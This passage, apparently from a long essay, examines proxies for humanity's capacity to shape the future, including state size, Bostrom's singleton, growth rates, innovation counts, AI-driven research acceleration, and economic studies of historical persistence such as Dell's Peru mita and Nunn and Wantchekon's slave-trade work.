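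In Taagepera's model, both numbers reach one, meaning a single world state, at the same date, which he put at around the year 4000. Newer data give about 4400 for land and 5300 for people. The two estimates should agree, so the 900-year gap is a good reason not to rely on either.

For a measure of control over people, the share of humanity living in the most populous state is more useful than its share of the land. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) report in *More People, Fewer States* that the population share tends to be the square root of the land share. Qing China around 1800 fits this well. It had about 11 percent of the world's land outside Antarctica, and the square root of 0.11 is 0.33. About a third of humanity lived there. (The rule doesn't apply to states that are the largest but not the most populous, such as Russia.)

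The largest state's share of the world's population is a poor proxy for humanity's capacity. That share has fallen by almost half since 1800, while people were inventing railways, vaccines and computers. India, now the most populous country, has less than a fifth of the world's people. The number of people in the largest state has risen more than fourfold over the same period, but mainly because the world's population has grown.

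A count of subjects also doesn't measure how much control the state has over each of them. A farmer in a remote Qing province might have dealt with the state only when taxes were due, whereas the government now licenses a Chinese farmer's tractor and decides what his children study.

It isn't even clear that living in a large state helped people to prosper. Empires bring peace over a wide area, but they also collect taxes to pay for it. Taagepera and Nemčok looked for a net benefit in population figures and found the evidence mixed. In the most populous states, density stayed between 5 and 10 people per square kilometre from 3000 BC to AD 500, although the world's population grew.

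### The Seshat databank

The Seshat database includes more direct measures of scale, such as the number of people in a state and in its biggest settlement. Seshat's *Social Scale* has 577 records for the biggest settlement. Qing China's biggest settlement had between 668,200 and 822,600 people in 1700, 890,892 in 1796 and 1,104,372 in 1910. It grew by 24 percent between 1796 and 1910, but that growth is a poor guide to the power of the Qing government. By 1910 the government had lost wars to Britain, France and Japan, and it fell less than two years later.

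The early records involve much more guesswork. For lowland south-west Iran before 4000 BC, where archaeologists see most of the settlements disappear, Seshat's *Social Complexity / Social Scale* assumes that a tenth of the earlier population remained. Giving the figure as a range at least shows some of the uncertainty.

The complexity scientist Peter Turchin draws on this kind of data in *The Great Holocene Transformation* (2025). In a review of the book, *Toward a New Universal History?*, the historian Walter Scheidel (2026) reports that a single scale of social complexity captures 79 percent of the variation among 536 past states and societies. Turchin found the scale with principal component analysis, which finds the combination of variables along which cases differ most. Societies with large populations also tend to have more levels of government, more writing and more developed money,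 so you can infer a good deal about the others from any one of these.

This makes scale a reasonable stand-in for complexity when other records are missing. But the result concerns how societies differ from one another, and a society with twice another's score can't necessarily do twice as much. The 79 percent also doesn't show that complex societies steer their future better, because the analysis would give the same result if they steered it worse.

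Turchin's explanation for the growth of large states fits some societies badly. It relies partly on warfare with horses, but the Inca built a huge and varied empire without them. Scheidel thinks the Inca's llamas do little to explain this. He is more impressed by James Bennett's simulation, which reproduces much of the rise and spread of states across Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BC to AD 1500 using very few variables and no individual rulers. If geography and farming explain that much, kings' decisions may have mattered less to the broad pattern than the colours on the map suggest, though they could still have determined which dynasty ruled or which religion it promoted.

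Scheidel says he is not assessing the substance of Turchin's book, so his essay is not an independent check of the results. He mostly discusses how little attention historians pay to such work. Among the 20 most recent works to cite one of Turchin's earlier books, he found a single paper by a historian, on Byzantium. Experts on particular societies are well placed to notice misleading numbers, so their absence from the debate weakens the evidence.

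### One decision-maker or many

None of these measures shows whether humanity can do more when control is concentrated. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the main argument that it can. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory, including taxation. A singleton might be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a shared moral code that people enforce on one another.

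All singletons share the advantage of being able to solve global coordination problems. In an arms race, two rivals may each spend a fifth of their output on weapons that only cancel out the other's. Both would prefer to stop, but neither trusts the other to. An authority above them could make both stop, which would free that output for sea walls or hospitals. Bostrom also has in mind a future race to colonise space, in which competitors would use up resources that everyone could otherwise have shared.

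If aggregate capacity means what people could do if they all agreed, a singleton adds nothing, because the rivals already had the power to disarm. But a singleton could add a great deal if the measure allows for how people actually treat one another.

Bostrom also describes the risks of a singleton. If one state among many adopts a disastrous policy, its neighbours may overtake it, its people may leave, and reformers can point to somewhere better. A singleton has no neighbours, so these checks are missing. If every government had a one-in-ten chance of becoming a tyranny in a given century, the average person would face the same risk under one world state as under ten equal ones. But the chance of everyone living under tyranny at once would be one in ten with a single state, and one in ten billion with ten states whose failures were unrelated. Real failures are often related, since wars and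 bad ideas cross borders, so ten states would offer less protection than that, but still some.

A good singleton could keep many different societies within it to reduce this danger, as Bostrom suggests, but nobody outside it could make it do so. The inhabitants of a democratic singleton would still decide what it did, but they could no longer leave or set up a rival if the democracy stopped working.

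A world authority that controlled only weapons, leaving everything else to separate states, could prevent an arms race with much less concentration of power than a full singleton. The case for a full singleton is therefore much weaker if inspectors can find dangerous technology by watching a few large factories. But some future weapons may be cheap and easy to build in secret, and an authority that had to find every hidden workshop would need to watch almost everybody, which would strengthen the case for a full singleton.

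Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, partly because people have moved from bands to city-states to nation states and international organisations. If one formed, surveillance and mind control might make it permanent. Its founders would then have the kind of power over their successors that Lewis feared.

Past empires did not last nearly that long. The median large state in Taagepera's data stayed above half its peak size for 130 years, and that duration has not changed in 5,000 years. States that grew faster tended to shrink sooner. But all of them had rivals or unconquered peoples beyond their borders, so they are weak evidence about how long a state with neither would survive.

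### Influence without control, and control without influence

Measures of political power miss the influence people have when others copy their ideas. In 1856 the Australian colonies of Victoria and South Australia, which had well under a million people between them, introduced a secret ballot with printed papers that the government supplied. Britain copied the idea in 1872, and most American states did so around 1890. The colonists had no control over voters in London or Boston, and CINC gives the colonies no score because neither was an independent state. Such measures also miss the influence of teachers and founders of religions who never held office.

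These measures also tend to assume that people will obey. In the late 1980s the Soviet Union made more steel than any other country and had one of the world's largest armies. Then the government relaxed its restraints, people dared to speak up, and by the end of 1991 the country had broken up. Taagepera admits that no approach clearly predicted this. Peasants who hide grain and soldiers who refuse to fire also have some power, but it appears in the figures only after they use it, usually as a sudden loss for the ruler.

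A ruler may also make little use of his control to influence the distant future. A king who expects his cousins to depose him within two years has more reason to pay his guards than to plant oaks. He could still plant them, so his short horizon reduces the influence he exercises, not humanity's capacity. His short horizon matters more where nobody can plant without his permission, because people who care about the next century then cannot act on that concern.

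Some control ends when the ruler dies. Alexander the Great ruled from Greece to the Indus in 324 BC, and after his death the following year his generals fought over the empire and divided it. A count of his subjects in 324 BC would be the same whether or not he had an heir who could keep the empire united.

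## Measuring capacity by the rate of change

Parfit's first reason for calling the present the hinge of history was that the world had never changed so fast. People can have plenty of wealth and energy but little left to decide, whereas fast change suggests that some important questions about the future are still open. The rate of change also measures an overall level, because the whole world can speed up or slow down together.

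### Growth that cannot last

MacAskill doubts that the present is the most influential time in history, but he calls rapid growth the strongest argument that it is. The world economy grows by about 3.5 percent a year. If it grew by only 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, it would be about 10^86 times as large, or 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth like today's must therefore stop long before then, and it started only about 250 years ago. If civilization lasts for millions of years, growth will be slow or absent in nearly all of them.

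Rapid growth alone shows only that the present is unusual. MacAskill connects growth to influence through technology. The future may depend heavily on how people handle a few critical inventions, such as very dangerous weapons or advanced artificial intelligence. The faster people develop new technologies, the more likely they are to reach a critical one in any given century.

Suppose people have 10,000 inventions still to make, five of which are critical, and the inventions come in random order. A century with 100 inventions has about a 5 percent chance of including at least one critical invention, while a century with 1,000 has a 41 percent chance.

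Humanity meets five critical inventions whether it makes 100 inventions a century or 1,000, but it meets them over 10,000 years at the slower rate and within 1,000 years at the faster one. Speed therefore gives the people of a fast century more to decide and leaves less for those who come later, but it doesn't increase what humanity decides over its whole history.

MacAskill also points out that the argument doesn't distinguish the present century from others with fast growth. If growth stays fast for another thousand years, the argument applies equally to all ten centuries.

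### Systems that are still taking shape

The economist Robin Hanson, whom MacAskill credits with the calculation about growth, has another reason to associate change with influence. In *Long Legacies And Fights In An Uncaring Universe*, he argues that most attempts to influence the distant future fail because some physical, biological or social balance pulls most things people might alter back toward their present state.

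One way around this is to influence a system that is flexible now but will become rigid later. Hanson's examples include children, young firms, growing empires and new technologies. The people who set the early standards for AM radio and fax machines had an unusually large effect on them, though that effect shrank when these technologies fell out of use. Hanson describes the farming and industrial revolutions as periods of unusually great change, and suggests saving resources for the next such revolution, when they may have more influence.

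A system can be most flexible before it changes fastest. Suppose a telephone network will eventually have a million telephones. With 10,000 telephones it grows by 49.5 percent a year, which adds about 5,000. With 500,000 it grows by 25 percent, which adds 125,000. Changing the design of the plug is easier when there are only 10,000 telephones to replace, and at that point the percentage growth rate is high but few telephones are being added.

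Hanson's argument therefore fits a percentage rate of growth better, while MacAskill's depends on the number of inventions people make in a century. These two measures can move in opposite directions. If people know 10,000 inventions and add 100 a year, their stock grows by 1 percent. If they know 50,000 and add 300 a year, it grows by only 0.6 percent, but they are making new inventions three times as fast.

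### Change that nobody can plan for or steer

One objection MacAskill raises to his own argument is that rapid change defeats long-term plans. In a stable world, people who care about distant generations have an advantage, because most other people leave good long-term projects undone. When technology changes quickly, nobody can tell which of those projects will still make sense. For example, a merchant in 1880 might leave money to keep his city's horse troughs full for ever, but fifty years later the city would have hardly any horses.

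This is a serious objection to measuring influentialness by speed, because influentialness depends on knowing what will do good. It matters less for aggregate capacity. The merchant's generation changed the city of 1930 a great deal, partly by inventing the car, even though the merchant backed the wrong project.

Change may also be fast because nobody can control it, as in an epidemic or a bank run. Such periods would score very high on a measure based on the rate of change.

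### Arriving sooner or going somewhere else

Even change that people control may only bring forward what was going to happen anyway. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord separates such cases from others by drawing the future as a curve. The height of the curve, *v*, is the value of humanity's situation at a given time, in units per year. The area under it is the value of the whole future.

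Ord considers four simple ways to alter the curve:

- An advancement shifts it to the left, so everything happens a fixed number of years sooner.
- A speed-up compresses it sideways, so people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010.
- A gain raises it by a fixed amount at every date.
- An enhancement raises it by a fixed percentage at every date.

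If value rises in a straight line from 1 unit a year now to 11 units a year when humanity ends in 1,000 years, it averages 6 units a year and totals 6,000. An advancement of ten years skips the first ten years of this curve, worth about 10 units. If the end date is fixed, perhaps by an asteroid, people also get ten extra years at the top, worth about 110 units, so the future improves by about 100. But if the end also comes ten years sooner, for instance because people destroy themselves with a technology they invent ten years earlier, the future is worth about 10 units less.

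The table gives the results for this curve and for one that rises between the same two heights over 10,000 years.

| Change | Effect if humanity lasts 1,000 years | Effect if humanity lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Everything ten years sooner, same end date | +100 | +100 |
| Everything ten years sooner, including the end | −10 | −10 |
| Progress 1% faster, same end date | +50 | +500 |
| Progress 1% faster, with the end sooner to match | −59 | −594 |
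| Every year better by 0.1 units | +100 | +1,000 |
| Every year better by 1% | +60 | +600 |

If the future is ten times as long, a lasting improvement is worth ten times as much, but a one-off advancement is worth no more. Although Ord measures value and aggregate capacity includes changes for better or worse, the distinction between advancements and lasting changes matters for both. People who bring a technology forward by ten years change the dates of many events, but may change very little about what the world is like once everybody has the technology.

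It is also hard to make progress permanently faster. Agriculture probably did so, but people invented it independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers in any region may only have brought forward benefits that others would have produced later. Ord thinks the phonetic alphabet is a better candidate for a lasting speed-up, because it appeared only once. Historians still disagree about whether the Industrial Revolution would have happened at all if it had not started the way it did.

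Hanson is more impressed by the effects of faster growth. He calls speeding up or slowing down innovation the one robust way to have a big influence on the distant future, because a growing economy magnifies any small change in its size. At 2 percent growth, a world that is 1 percent richer than another is about six months ahead, and the absolute gap widens as long as both grow. But if physical limits eventually stop growth at the same level in both, the gap closes, and the only remaining difference is that one world reached that level about six months earlier.

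Hanson accepts that the magnification ends when growth slows. He still values an earlier arrival, because stars are wasting energy that our descendants could use. But he observes that most people care much more about what kind of future it will be than about when it starts.

In practice, nobody can advance everything by the same amount. Ord notes that progress in defensive technology or collective wisdom might lower the risk of extinction, which would change the path itself. An overall rate of change also doesn't capture the order in which inventions arrive, and a vaccine that arrives ten years before an engineered disease has a very different effect from one that arrives ten years after it.

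### Population, output and inventions

When change was fastest also depends on which rate is measured. Roodman (2020) reports in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that the world population growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by the time he wrote. By that measure, change was fastest more than half a century ago.

Although the population growth rate halved between 1968 and 2020, the number of people added each year rose slightly. In 1968, a population of about 3.5 billion grew by 2.1 percent, or roughly 75 million people. In 2020, a population of 7.8 billion grew at half that rate, adding about 80 million.

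Output growth has slowed less than population growth. Roodman puts world output in 2019 at $74 trillion in 1990 prices, twice as much as in 2000, or growth of about 3.7 percent a year. In those 19 years, people increased yearly output by as much as they had in all of earlier history. Part of that growth came from poorer countries such as China catching up with richer ones, which can't continue indefinitely.

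Population figures can also fail to reflect upheavals at all. A table in Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* puts the world population at 545 million in both 1600 and 1650, so the growth rate for those fifty years is zero, even though they included the Thirty Years' War and the collapse of China's Ming dynasty.

### A count of innovations since prehistory

Counting inventions comes closest to MacAskill's argument, which depends on how quickly people reach critical technologies. The broadest count so far is in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, a National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper by Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026). They started with all English Wikipedia articles on science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and used language models to pick out those about technological innovations and record when and where each innovation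 first worked, what kind of inventor made it and what it was for. Removing duplicates and ideas that never worked left 54,079 innovations, from a hunting weapon about 5 million years ago to the end of 1999.

The total number of innovations worldwide has risen sharply since the 18th century. Innovations per person have also increased enormously over the very long run, but not everywhere. In Britain, they were extraordinarily high during and after the First Industrial Revolution and have stagnated since. In Germany and France, they fell after the Second World War, while in the United States they rose steadily for more than two centuries.

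Invention is also much more concentrated than population or output. Over the past three centuries, one or two countries at a time, with less than a tenth of the world's people, produced half its innovations. Other countries grew rich by adopting inventions from elsewhere. Between 1950 and 2000, income per person rose about sixfold in China and elevenfold in Japan, though both countries produced only modest numbers of inventions. Buera and colleagues also find that growth in other countries tends to rise after the leading country innovates more. In their model, obstacles to adopting technology explain nearly nine-tenths of the differences in income per person between countries by 1900.

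A global count of inventions is a poor guide to how most people's lives are changing at the time. Buera and colleagues date Watt's steam engine to 1776, but most of the world didn't use steam power until long afterwards. People who adopt a technology can influence the future as much as its inventors, for instance by deciding whether to use it for irrigation or war.

Buera and colleagues' data come from English Wikipedia, which could favour English-speaking countries. They checked the data against patents from 1970 to 1999 and found that countries with more innovations per person also tended to have more patents per person. English-speaking countries did not have systematically more Wikipedia innovations than their patents would suggest. This makes comparisons between modern countries more credible, but it is weak evidence about comparisons between centuries. A minor improvement to a computer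 in 1985 may have its own article, while nobody recorded most of the improvements medieval farmers made to their ploughs. Some of the rise since the 18th century may therefore reflect better records.

The count also gives every innovation the same weight. MacAskill's argument depends on how many were critical, and the invention of nuclear weapons could matter more than a thousand new kitchen gadgets.

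### Why growth might rise with size

Kremer's model explains why growth could have sped up over thousands of years. It assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Doubling the population therefore doubles the number of new ideas, and everyone can use an idea without using it up. So the growth rate of technology is *g* × *N*, where *N* is the population and *g* is the research productivity of one person.

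Kremer combines this with the view of the economist Thomas Malthus that population expands until income falls back to a fixed level. In the formula behind DeLong's index of technology, income falls by the exponent *a* as more people share the same land. If income stays constant, population has to grow 1/*a* times as fast as technology, which gives

growth rate of population = (*g* / *a*) × *N*

With *a* at one-third, a 0.1 percent improvement in technology supports 0.3 percent more people.

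Doubling the population therefore doubles its growth rate. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, the one after that 250, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 2,000 years. In 1960, the scientist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and, apparently as a joke, predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

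Kremer knew that the simple version didn't match the recent slowdown. In a fuller version, population takes time to respond to better technology, so incomes rise. Once people are rich enough, they have fewer children as they get richer, and population growth falls.

Kremer also reports that among societies with no technological contact, those that started with larger populations later had faster technological change. This comparison is useful evidence because population and technology could rise together over time for many reasons. Buera and colleagues find that population explains little about which modern countries innovate most, but that doesn't refute Kremer, because even a small modern country has access to ideas from the whole world.

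If Kremer's model is right, the rate of change adds little to a measure of capacity for most of history, because ranking centuries by how fast the population grew would give the same order as ranking them by population size.

Roodman applies a similar idea to output. In his basic equation,

growth rate of output = *s* × *Y*^*B*

where *Y* is world output and *s* is a constant. If *B* is 0, growth is steady, and if *B* is 1, doubling output doubles its growth rate. Roodman estimates *B* at about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent.

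He shows why this can happen with an example economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output. Doubling technology as well makes those inputs twice as productive, so output quadruples. People then have four times as much to invest, and each of the four inputs grows from two units to six. Output becomes 6 × 6 = 36, a ninefold increase, compared with fourfold in the first round.

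Roodman added random shocks to the equation and fitted it to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He then simulated 10,000 histories. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, which is a good fit. But when he continued the simulations from 2019, half reached infinite output by 2047, and almost none avoided it altogether.

He doesn't expect infinite output, because real inventions take time to spread and resources can run out. In one version of his model, the economy grows explosively, uses up its natural resources and collapses. He concludes that the economy's long-run path is unstable and could lead to either a boom or a crash. In the version that ends in collapse, output would be changing very fast while people were losing the means to influence it.

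Recent growth doesn't fit the equation well either. The smooth curve that leads to 2047 implies growth of about 6 percent a year in 2019, well above the actual rate. Roodman acknowledges that growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than his model predicts.

### Steady acceleration or a few big steps

The researcher Ben Garfinkel argues that the early data are too weak to show that growth sped up gradually. Growth may instead have been roughly steady for long periods and then jumped at about the time of the Industrial Revolution, and perhaps also when farming began. When he tested whether population size was linked to population growth rate in the figures up to 1700, he couldn't rule out steady exponential growth. He puts little weight on that result, though, because it comes from the same poor data.

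Kremer's figures illustrate the problem. They put world population at 5 million in 5000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 610 million in 1700. HYDE gives a margin of error of 75 percent for AD 1. The table shows how the growth rates change if only the AD 1 figure is wrong by that much.

| Population in AD 1 | Yearly growth, 5000 BC to AD 1 | Yearly growth, AD 1 to 1700 |
|---|---|---|
| 43 million | 0.04% | 0.16% |
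| 170 million | 0.07% | 0.08% |
| 298 million | 0.08% | 0.04% |

The growth rate almost quadrupled with the lowest figure, hardly changed with the middle one, and halved with the highest. Whether growth appears to have steadily accelerated, stayed constant or slowed therefore depends on a single uncertain number.

Garfinkel also thinks the economies differed too much for one equation to cover them all. Farming societies depended on plants and animals for nearly all their energy, while industrial ones have fossil fuels and organised research. Even the rise in population between 1500 and 1800 may owe a lot to an unusual event, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas.

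One reply is that growth must have sped up before the Industrial Revolution. If population had grown from 10,000 BC to AD 1 at the rate that Kremer's figures give for AD 1 to 1700, it would have increased about 1,800-fold, but it increased only about 40-fold. Bad data can't explain a gap that large. But much of the gap comes from very slow growth before 5000 BC, so it is as consistent with a jump in the growth rate after farming began as with gradual acceleration.

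Roodman accepts much of the case that growth came in jumps. When fitted only to data up to 1700, his model put actual output in 1820 at the 95th percentile of its predictions, and output was again surprisingly high in 1870 and 1913. Three such results in a row suggest that the 19th century broke with the earlier pattern. But he replies to Garfinkel that growth can accelerate without limit for any value of *B* above 0, not just 1. He also argues that a history of jumps is no more reassuring about the future, because each past jump made growth much faster and another could bring enormous change within a short time.

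That seems right for forecasting, but the rate of change is still a poor measure of past capacity. If growth was roughly constant for most of the farming era, the measure gives AD 100 and AD 1600 about the same score, even though people in 1600 had printing, ocean-going ships and several times as many workers.

### A century of progress in ten years

The most prominent recent use of this proxy is about AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, we should expect about a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. In a summary with the same title for the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, they say that the cognitive labour of AI models is growing more than twentyfold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. If AI did a large part of the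 world's research, the growth rate of total research effort would move closer to that of AI labour.

They think this would happen even if AI did not improve itself, developers stopped increasing the computing power they use and algorithms improved more slowly than they do now. New weapons, AI-enabled dictatorships, races to claim resources in space and digital beings with moral claims could then arrive in rapid succession, and people would have to make decisions about each that are hard to reverse. This applies MacAskill's earlier argument about critical inventions to a period in which people would encounter them ten times as fast.

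Critics object that the two growth rates don't measure the same thing. The AI figure includes better computers and software, while the human figure leaves out the better tools that researchers get every year. This criticism is fair, but human tools would have to improve by a very large amount to close a gap between 5 percent and twentyfold, so the argument depends more on how completely AI can replace human researchers.

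Research also includes work that thinking faster may not speed up, such as growing crops, building factories and following patients for years. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and the other tenth took as long as before, research would go ten times as fast, and a century of progress would fit into a decade. If a third of the work took as long as before, research would go at most three times as fast.

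Faster research wouldn't automatically speed up the institutions that have to respond to it. If technology advanced ten times faster than it does now, a parliament that takes two years to pass a law would face what is now 20 years' worth of new technology in that time. AI might help its members understand the choices and draft better laws, but they would still need time to negotiate and win the public's consent. People living through such rapid change could have far more to decide than any earlier generation and much less time for each decision.

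## Testing a proxy against effects that lasted

We can also judge a proxy by checking it against history. If wealth, energy or the rate of change tracks humanity's capacity to influence the future, periods with high values should, on average, have left bigger or longer-lasting effects than periods with low ones. People don't use all the capacity they have, so one rich century that left no lasting effects is only weak evidence against wealth as a proxy. But a proxy that had no connection with lasting effects over many periods would be hard to defend.

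### How to run the test

You would first have to choose the periods without looking at their later effects. For example, you could take every region of the world at 200-year intervals from 1000 BC to AD 1600, estimate its output at each date, and draw twenty cases at random from the top quarter and twenty from the bottom quarter. Most of the forty would be places and periods that few people know about.

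You would also have to decide in advance what to look for and how long after each event to look for it. A fixed delay, such as 400 years, is fairer than checking everything today, because the effects of recent events have had less time to fade.

Testing a proxy against lasting effects would require a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened otherwise. Effective Thesis' *Historical Persistence and Contingency*, a guide for students choosing a research topic, distinguishes how long a feature of the world lasts from how much it depended on one agent's decision at one time. Farming has lasted for thousands of years, but it depended little on any one people because several invented it independently.

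Finally, you would measure how much of the effect remains. Suppose a king raises school attendance in one province from 20 to 40 percent, while the neighbouring province stays at 20. If attendance 400 years later is 95 percent in the first province and 90 percent in the second, the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 5, so a quarter of the effect remains. If the gap shrinks at a steady rate, it halves every 200 years, and after 2,000 years it would be about 0.02 points.

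### Starting from famous successes

Listing important events and asking what the societies behind them had in common is much easier, but it gives misleading answers because the list leaves out failed attempts. Suppose that 15 of 20 listed events happened in rich societies, which would look like good evidence for wealth as a proxy. If people in rich societies made 150 serious attempts to change the future and people in poor ones made 50, one attempt in ten succeeded in both. You can't compare the two rates without counting the 180 failures.

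Fame is also a poor guide to which effects lasted. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* warns that people take the importance of past events for granted, and that countless events seemed momentous at the time but are now forgotten. Nearly everyone now lives by a seven-day week, but few people would list its ancient Near Eastern inventors among the most influential people in history. Rich societies also leave more buildings and documents behind, so historians are more likely to know about their successes.

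### Religions, a constitution and an empire

The following cases are all famous, so they can't show how often high values of a proxy go with lasting effects. They can only be counterexamples to the idea that a high value is necessary or sufficient for them.

DeLong estimates that around the time Jesus was born, the world produced about one five-hundredth of what it produced in 2000. Its population was growing by less than a tenth of a percent a year. Six centuries later, Muhammad began preaching in a part of Arabia with no large state. More than half of the world's people are now Christians or Muslims.

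Wealth and political power helped these religions spread. Early Christians travelled on Roman roads between cities, and the emperor Constantine supported them in the 4th century. But worshippers of the god Mithras used the same roads and included many soldiers, and their religion died out. Any measure of the Roman Empire's wealth or power gives the same figure for both religions. The founders of the religions that lasted also shaped movements that were still small, which fits Hanson's advice to influence systems while they are young.

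It is very uncertain what would have happened if Christianity had failed. Another religion with similar teachings might have taken its place, and then much of what looks like the influence of a few people in Judea would have happened anyway.

The United States constitution is a shorter-lived example. In January 1787, a few months before the Philadelphia Convention, John Adams published a defence of the American states' constitutions. He wrote that the institutions being made in America would not wholly wear out for thousands of years, so it was very important to begin them well. The country then had about 4 million people, less than half a percent of humanity.

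The federal constitution has lasted almost 240 years, with 27 amendments. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill says the founders' liberal values have survived for over 250 years in a modified but recognisable form. That is about an eighth of 2,000 years, the shortest time Adams's words allow. Some of those values were already spreading in Britain and France, so only part of their later success depended on what the Americans did.

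The Mongol Empire would score far higher than either on most of the proxies. By 1279 Genghis Khan's descendants ruled perhaps a quarter of humanity, in lands that stretched from Korea to the Black Sea and included all of China. But the empire had already split into rival states. The rulers of the three western states adopted Islam, the religion of many of their subjects, and the Ming dynasty drove the Mongols out of Beijing in 1368. Few Mongol institutions lasted long after Mongol rule ended, although China's provinces partly descend from Mongol administrative units.

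The Mongol conquests had lasting effects, since they killed millions of people and ended several dynasties. So the empire does badly on the test if you look for surviving institutions, but much better if you count any difference it made to the course of history.

### Forced labour in Peru

Economists have studied lasting effects more carefully, usually by comparing neighbouring places. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell 2010) examines forced labour that the Spanish government ran from 1573 to 1812. More than 200 indigenous communities inside a boundary had to keep a seventh of their adult men at work in the silver mines of Potosí or the mercury mines of Huancavelica, while communities outside it sent nobody.

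Dell studied a stretch of that boundary in southern Peru where altitude and ethnic composition were similar on both sides. Tax records from just before 1573 showed no difference between the two sides. She used a method called regression discontinuity to look for a sudden jump at the boundary that gradual changes in geography couldn't explain. In 2001, household consumption was about 25 percent lower in the districts that had supplied workers. Stunted growth was about 6 percentage points more common among schoolchildren there.

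These differences probably lasted because of what landowners and the government did later. Colonial officials had restricted large private estates in the conscripted districts to keep workers available for the mines. Landowners elsewhere had secure property and used their connections to get roads built. After forced labour ended, the Peruvian government abolished communal landholding in the conscripted districts but didn't give peasants land titles they could enforce. Others seized much of the peasants' land, and rebellions followed.

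Dell offers this explanation as a hypothesis. If it is right, a better land law in the 19th century might have removed much of the gap. Even if you had known exactly how many men the Spanish conscripted (about 17,500 at a time), you could not have predicted whether the effect would last 20 years or 200.

The result also doesn't show whether the effect faded, or how fast, because nobody surveyed household consumption in 1812. The 25 percent could be a small remnant of the original gap, or the gap could have grown.

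### The slave trade and mistrust

Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, looked for an effect of the slave trade on attitudes. Figures in Nunn (2011), *Empirical Evidence on the Long-Term Impacts of Africa's Slave Trades*, add up to about 18 million people taken from Africa between 1400 and 1913, over half of them in the 18th century. As the trade went on, people began to kidnap and sell their own neighbours. A missionary interviewed 144 former slaves in Sierra Leone in the 1840s, and almost 20 percent of them had been sold by relatives or friends. Suspicion was useful in such a society, and parents may have passed the habit on to their children.

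Nunn and Wantchekon combined records of how many people slave traders took from each ethnic group with a 2005 survey of Africans. Members of the groups that lost the most people trusted their relatives, neighbours and local government less. These groups may already have been less trusting before the trade, or differed in some other way, but unmeasured differences would have to matter between 3 and 11 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result.

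They also used distance from the coast, where the slave ships landed. Africans whose ancestors lived farther inland are more trusting today, but there is no clear relationship like this in Europe or Asia.

People who had moved kept their inherited attitudes but no longer lived under the bad local institutions they had left, which made it possible to separate the effects of the two. The history of a person's ethnic group mattered at least twice as much as the history of the place where they now lived.

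This study comes closer to testing a proxy than Dell's does, because it relates the size of an event to the size of its effect today. But it covers only one kind of event, and other events of the same size might have no lasting effect.

Nunn and Wantchekon accept that the effect may still be fading. They cite a study of Germany, where 45 years of division left people in the east more favourable to government intervention than people in the west. The study estimated that this difference would disappear 20 to 40 years after reunification.

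### Patterns that come from noise

Kelly (2019) argues in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* that many results like these could be accidents of geography. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so on a map with average income as height, rich areas form broad hills and poor areas form valleys. A map of medieval heresy trials would have hills and valleys too. Two such maps will often match quite well by chance, even if heresy trials are unrelated to modern incomes.

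Kelly tested this by generating pairs of unrelated random maps, taking values from both at the same 200 places, and checking whether one appeared to explain the other. Researchers usually judge this by the *t* statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. If there is no real effect, the *t* statistic should be above 2 or below −2 only about 5 percent of the time.

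| Distance at which places stop resembling each other (as a share of the map's width) | Unrelated maps with a *t* statistic above 2 | *t* statistic needed for a true 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Slightly more than 5% | About 2 |
| 0.1 | About 20% | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | Nearly half | 5.5 |

Kelly then examined 27 studies from leading economics journals and found that only about a quarter of the results were robust to this problem. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly checked 25 studies for broad geographical trends, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

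A later paper also called *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) retested one main result from each of 30 studies. It allowed for flexible geographical trends, then treated the data as a few large blocks instead of hundreds of independent places. Only two results remained significant at the 5 percent level. The table shows the *p*-values for the two studies discussed above. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no real effect, so lower values are stronger evidence.

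| Version of the analysis | Dell | Nunn and Wantchekon |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.001 | Below 0.001 |
| With a simple geographical trend | 0.32 | Below 0.001 |
| With a flexible geographical trend | Below 0.01 | 0.74 |
| With a flexible trend and large blocks | 0.19 | 0.58 |

(For Nunn and Wantchekon, the last two rows also control for the three main cities of western Nigeria.)

Dell's result disappears only with the simple trend, and Nunn and Wantchekon's only with the flexible trend, so both are weaker evidence than they first seemed. But a high *p*-value doesn't show that an effect is absent. Conley and Kelly usually end up with only four blocks, which makes all but very clear effects hard to detect, and they stress that they are not trying to disprove any particular study. Dell also had two independent sets of data, on consumption and on children's heights, and Conley and Kelly retested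 only one result from each paper.

The main reply, Voth's survey of the field, *Persistence* (2020), came before this latest round of tests. Voth accepts that researchers often credit the wrong cause, or try different analyses until one gives a significant result. But he questions whether the recent criticisms are valid and concludes that persistence is real. He thinks researchers should now study what makes an effect last and what ends it. He has a stake in the matter, since he co-wrote one of the studies that Conley and Kelly retested.

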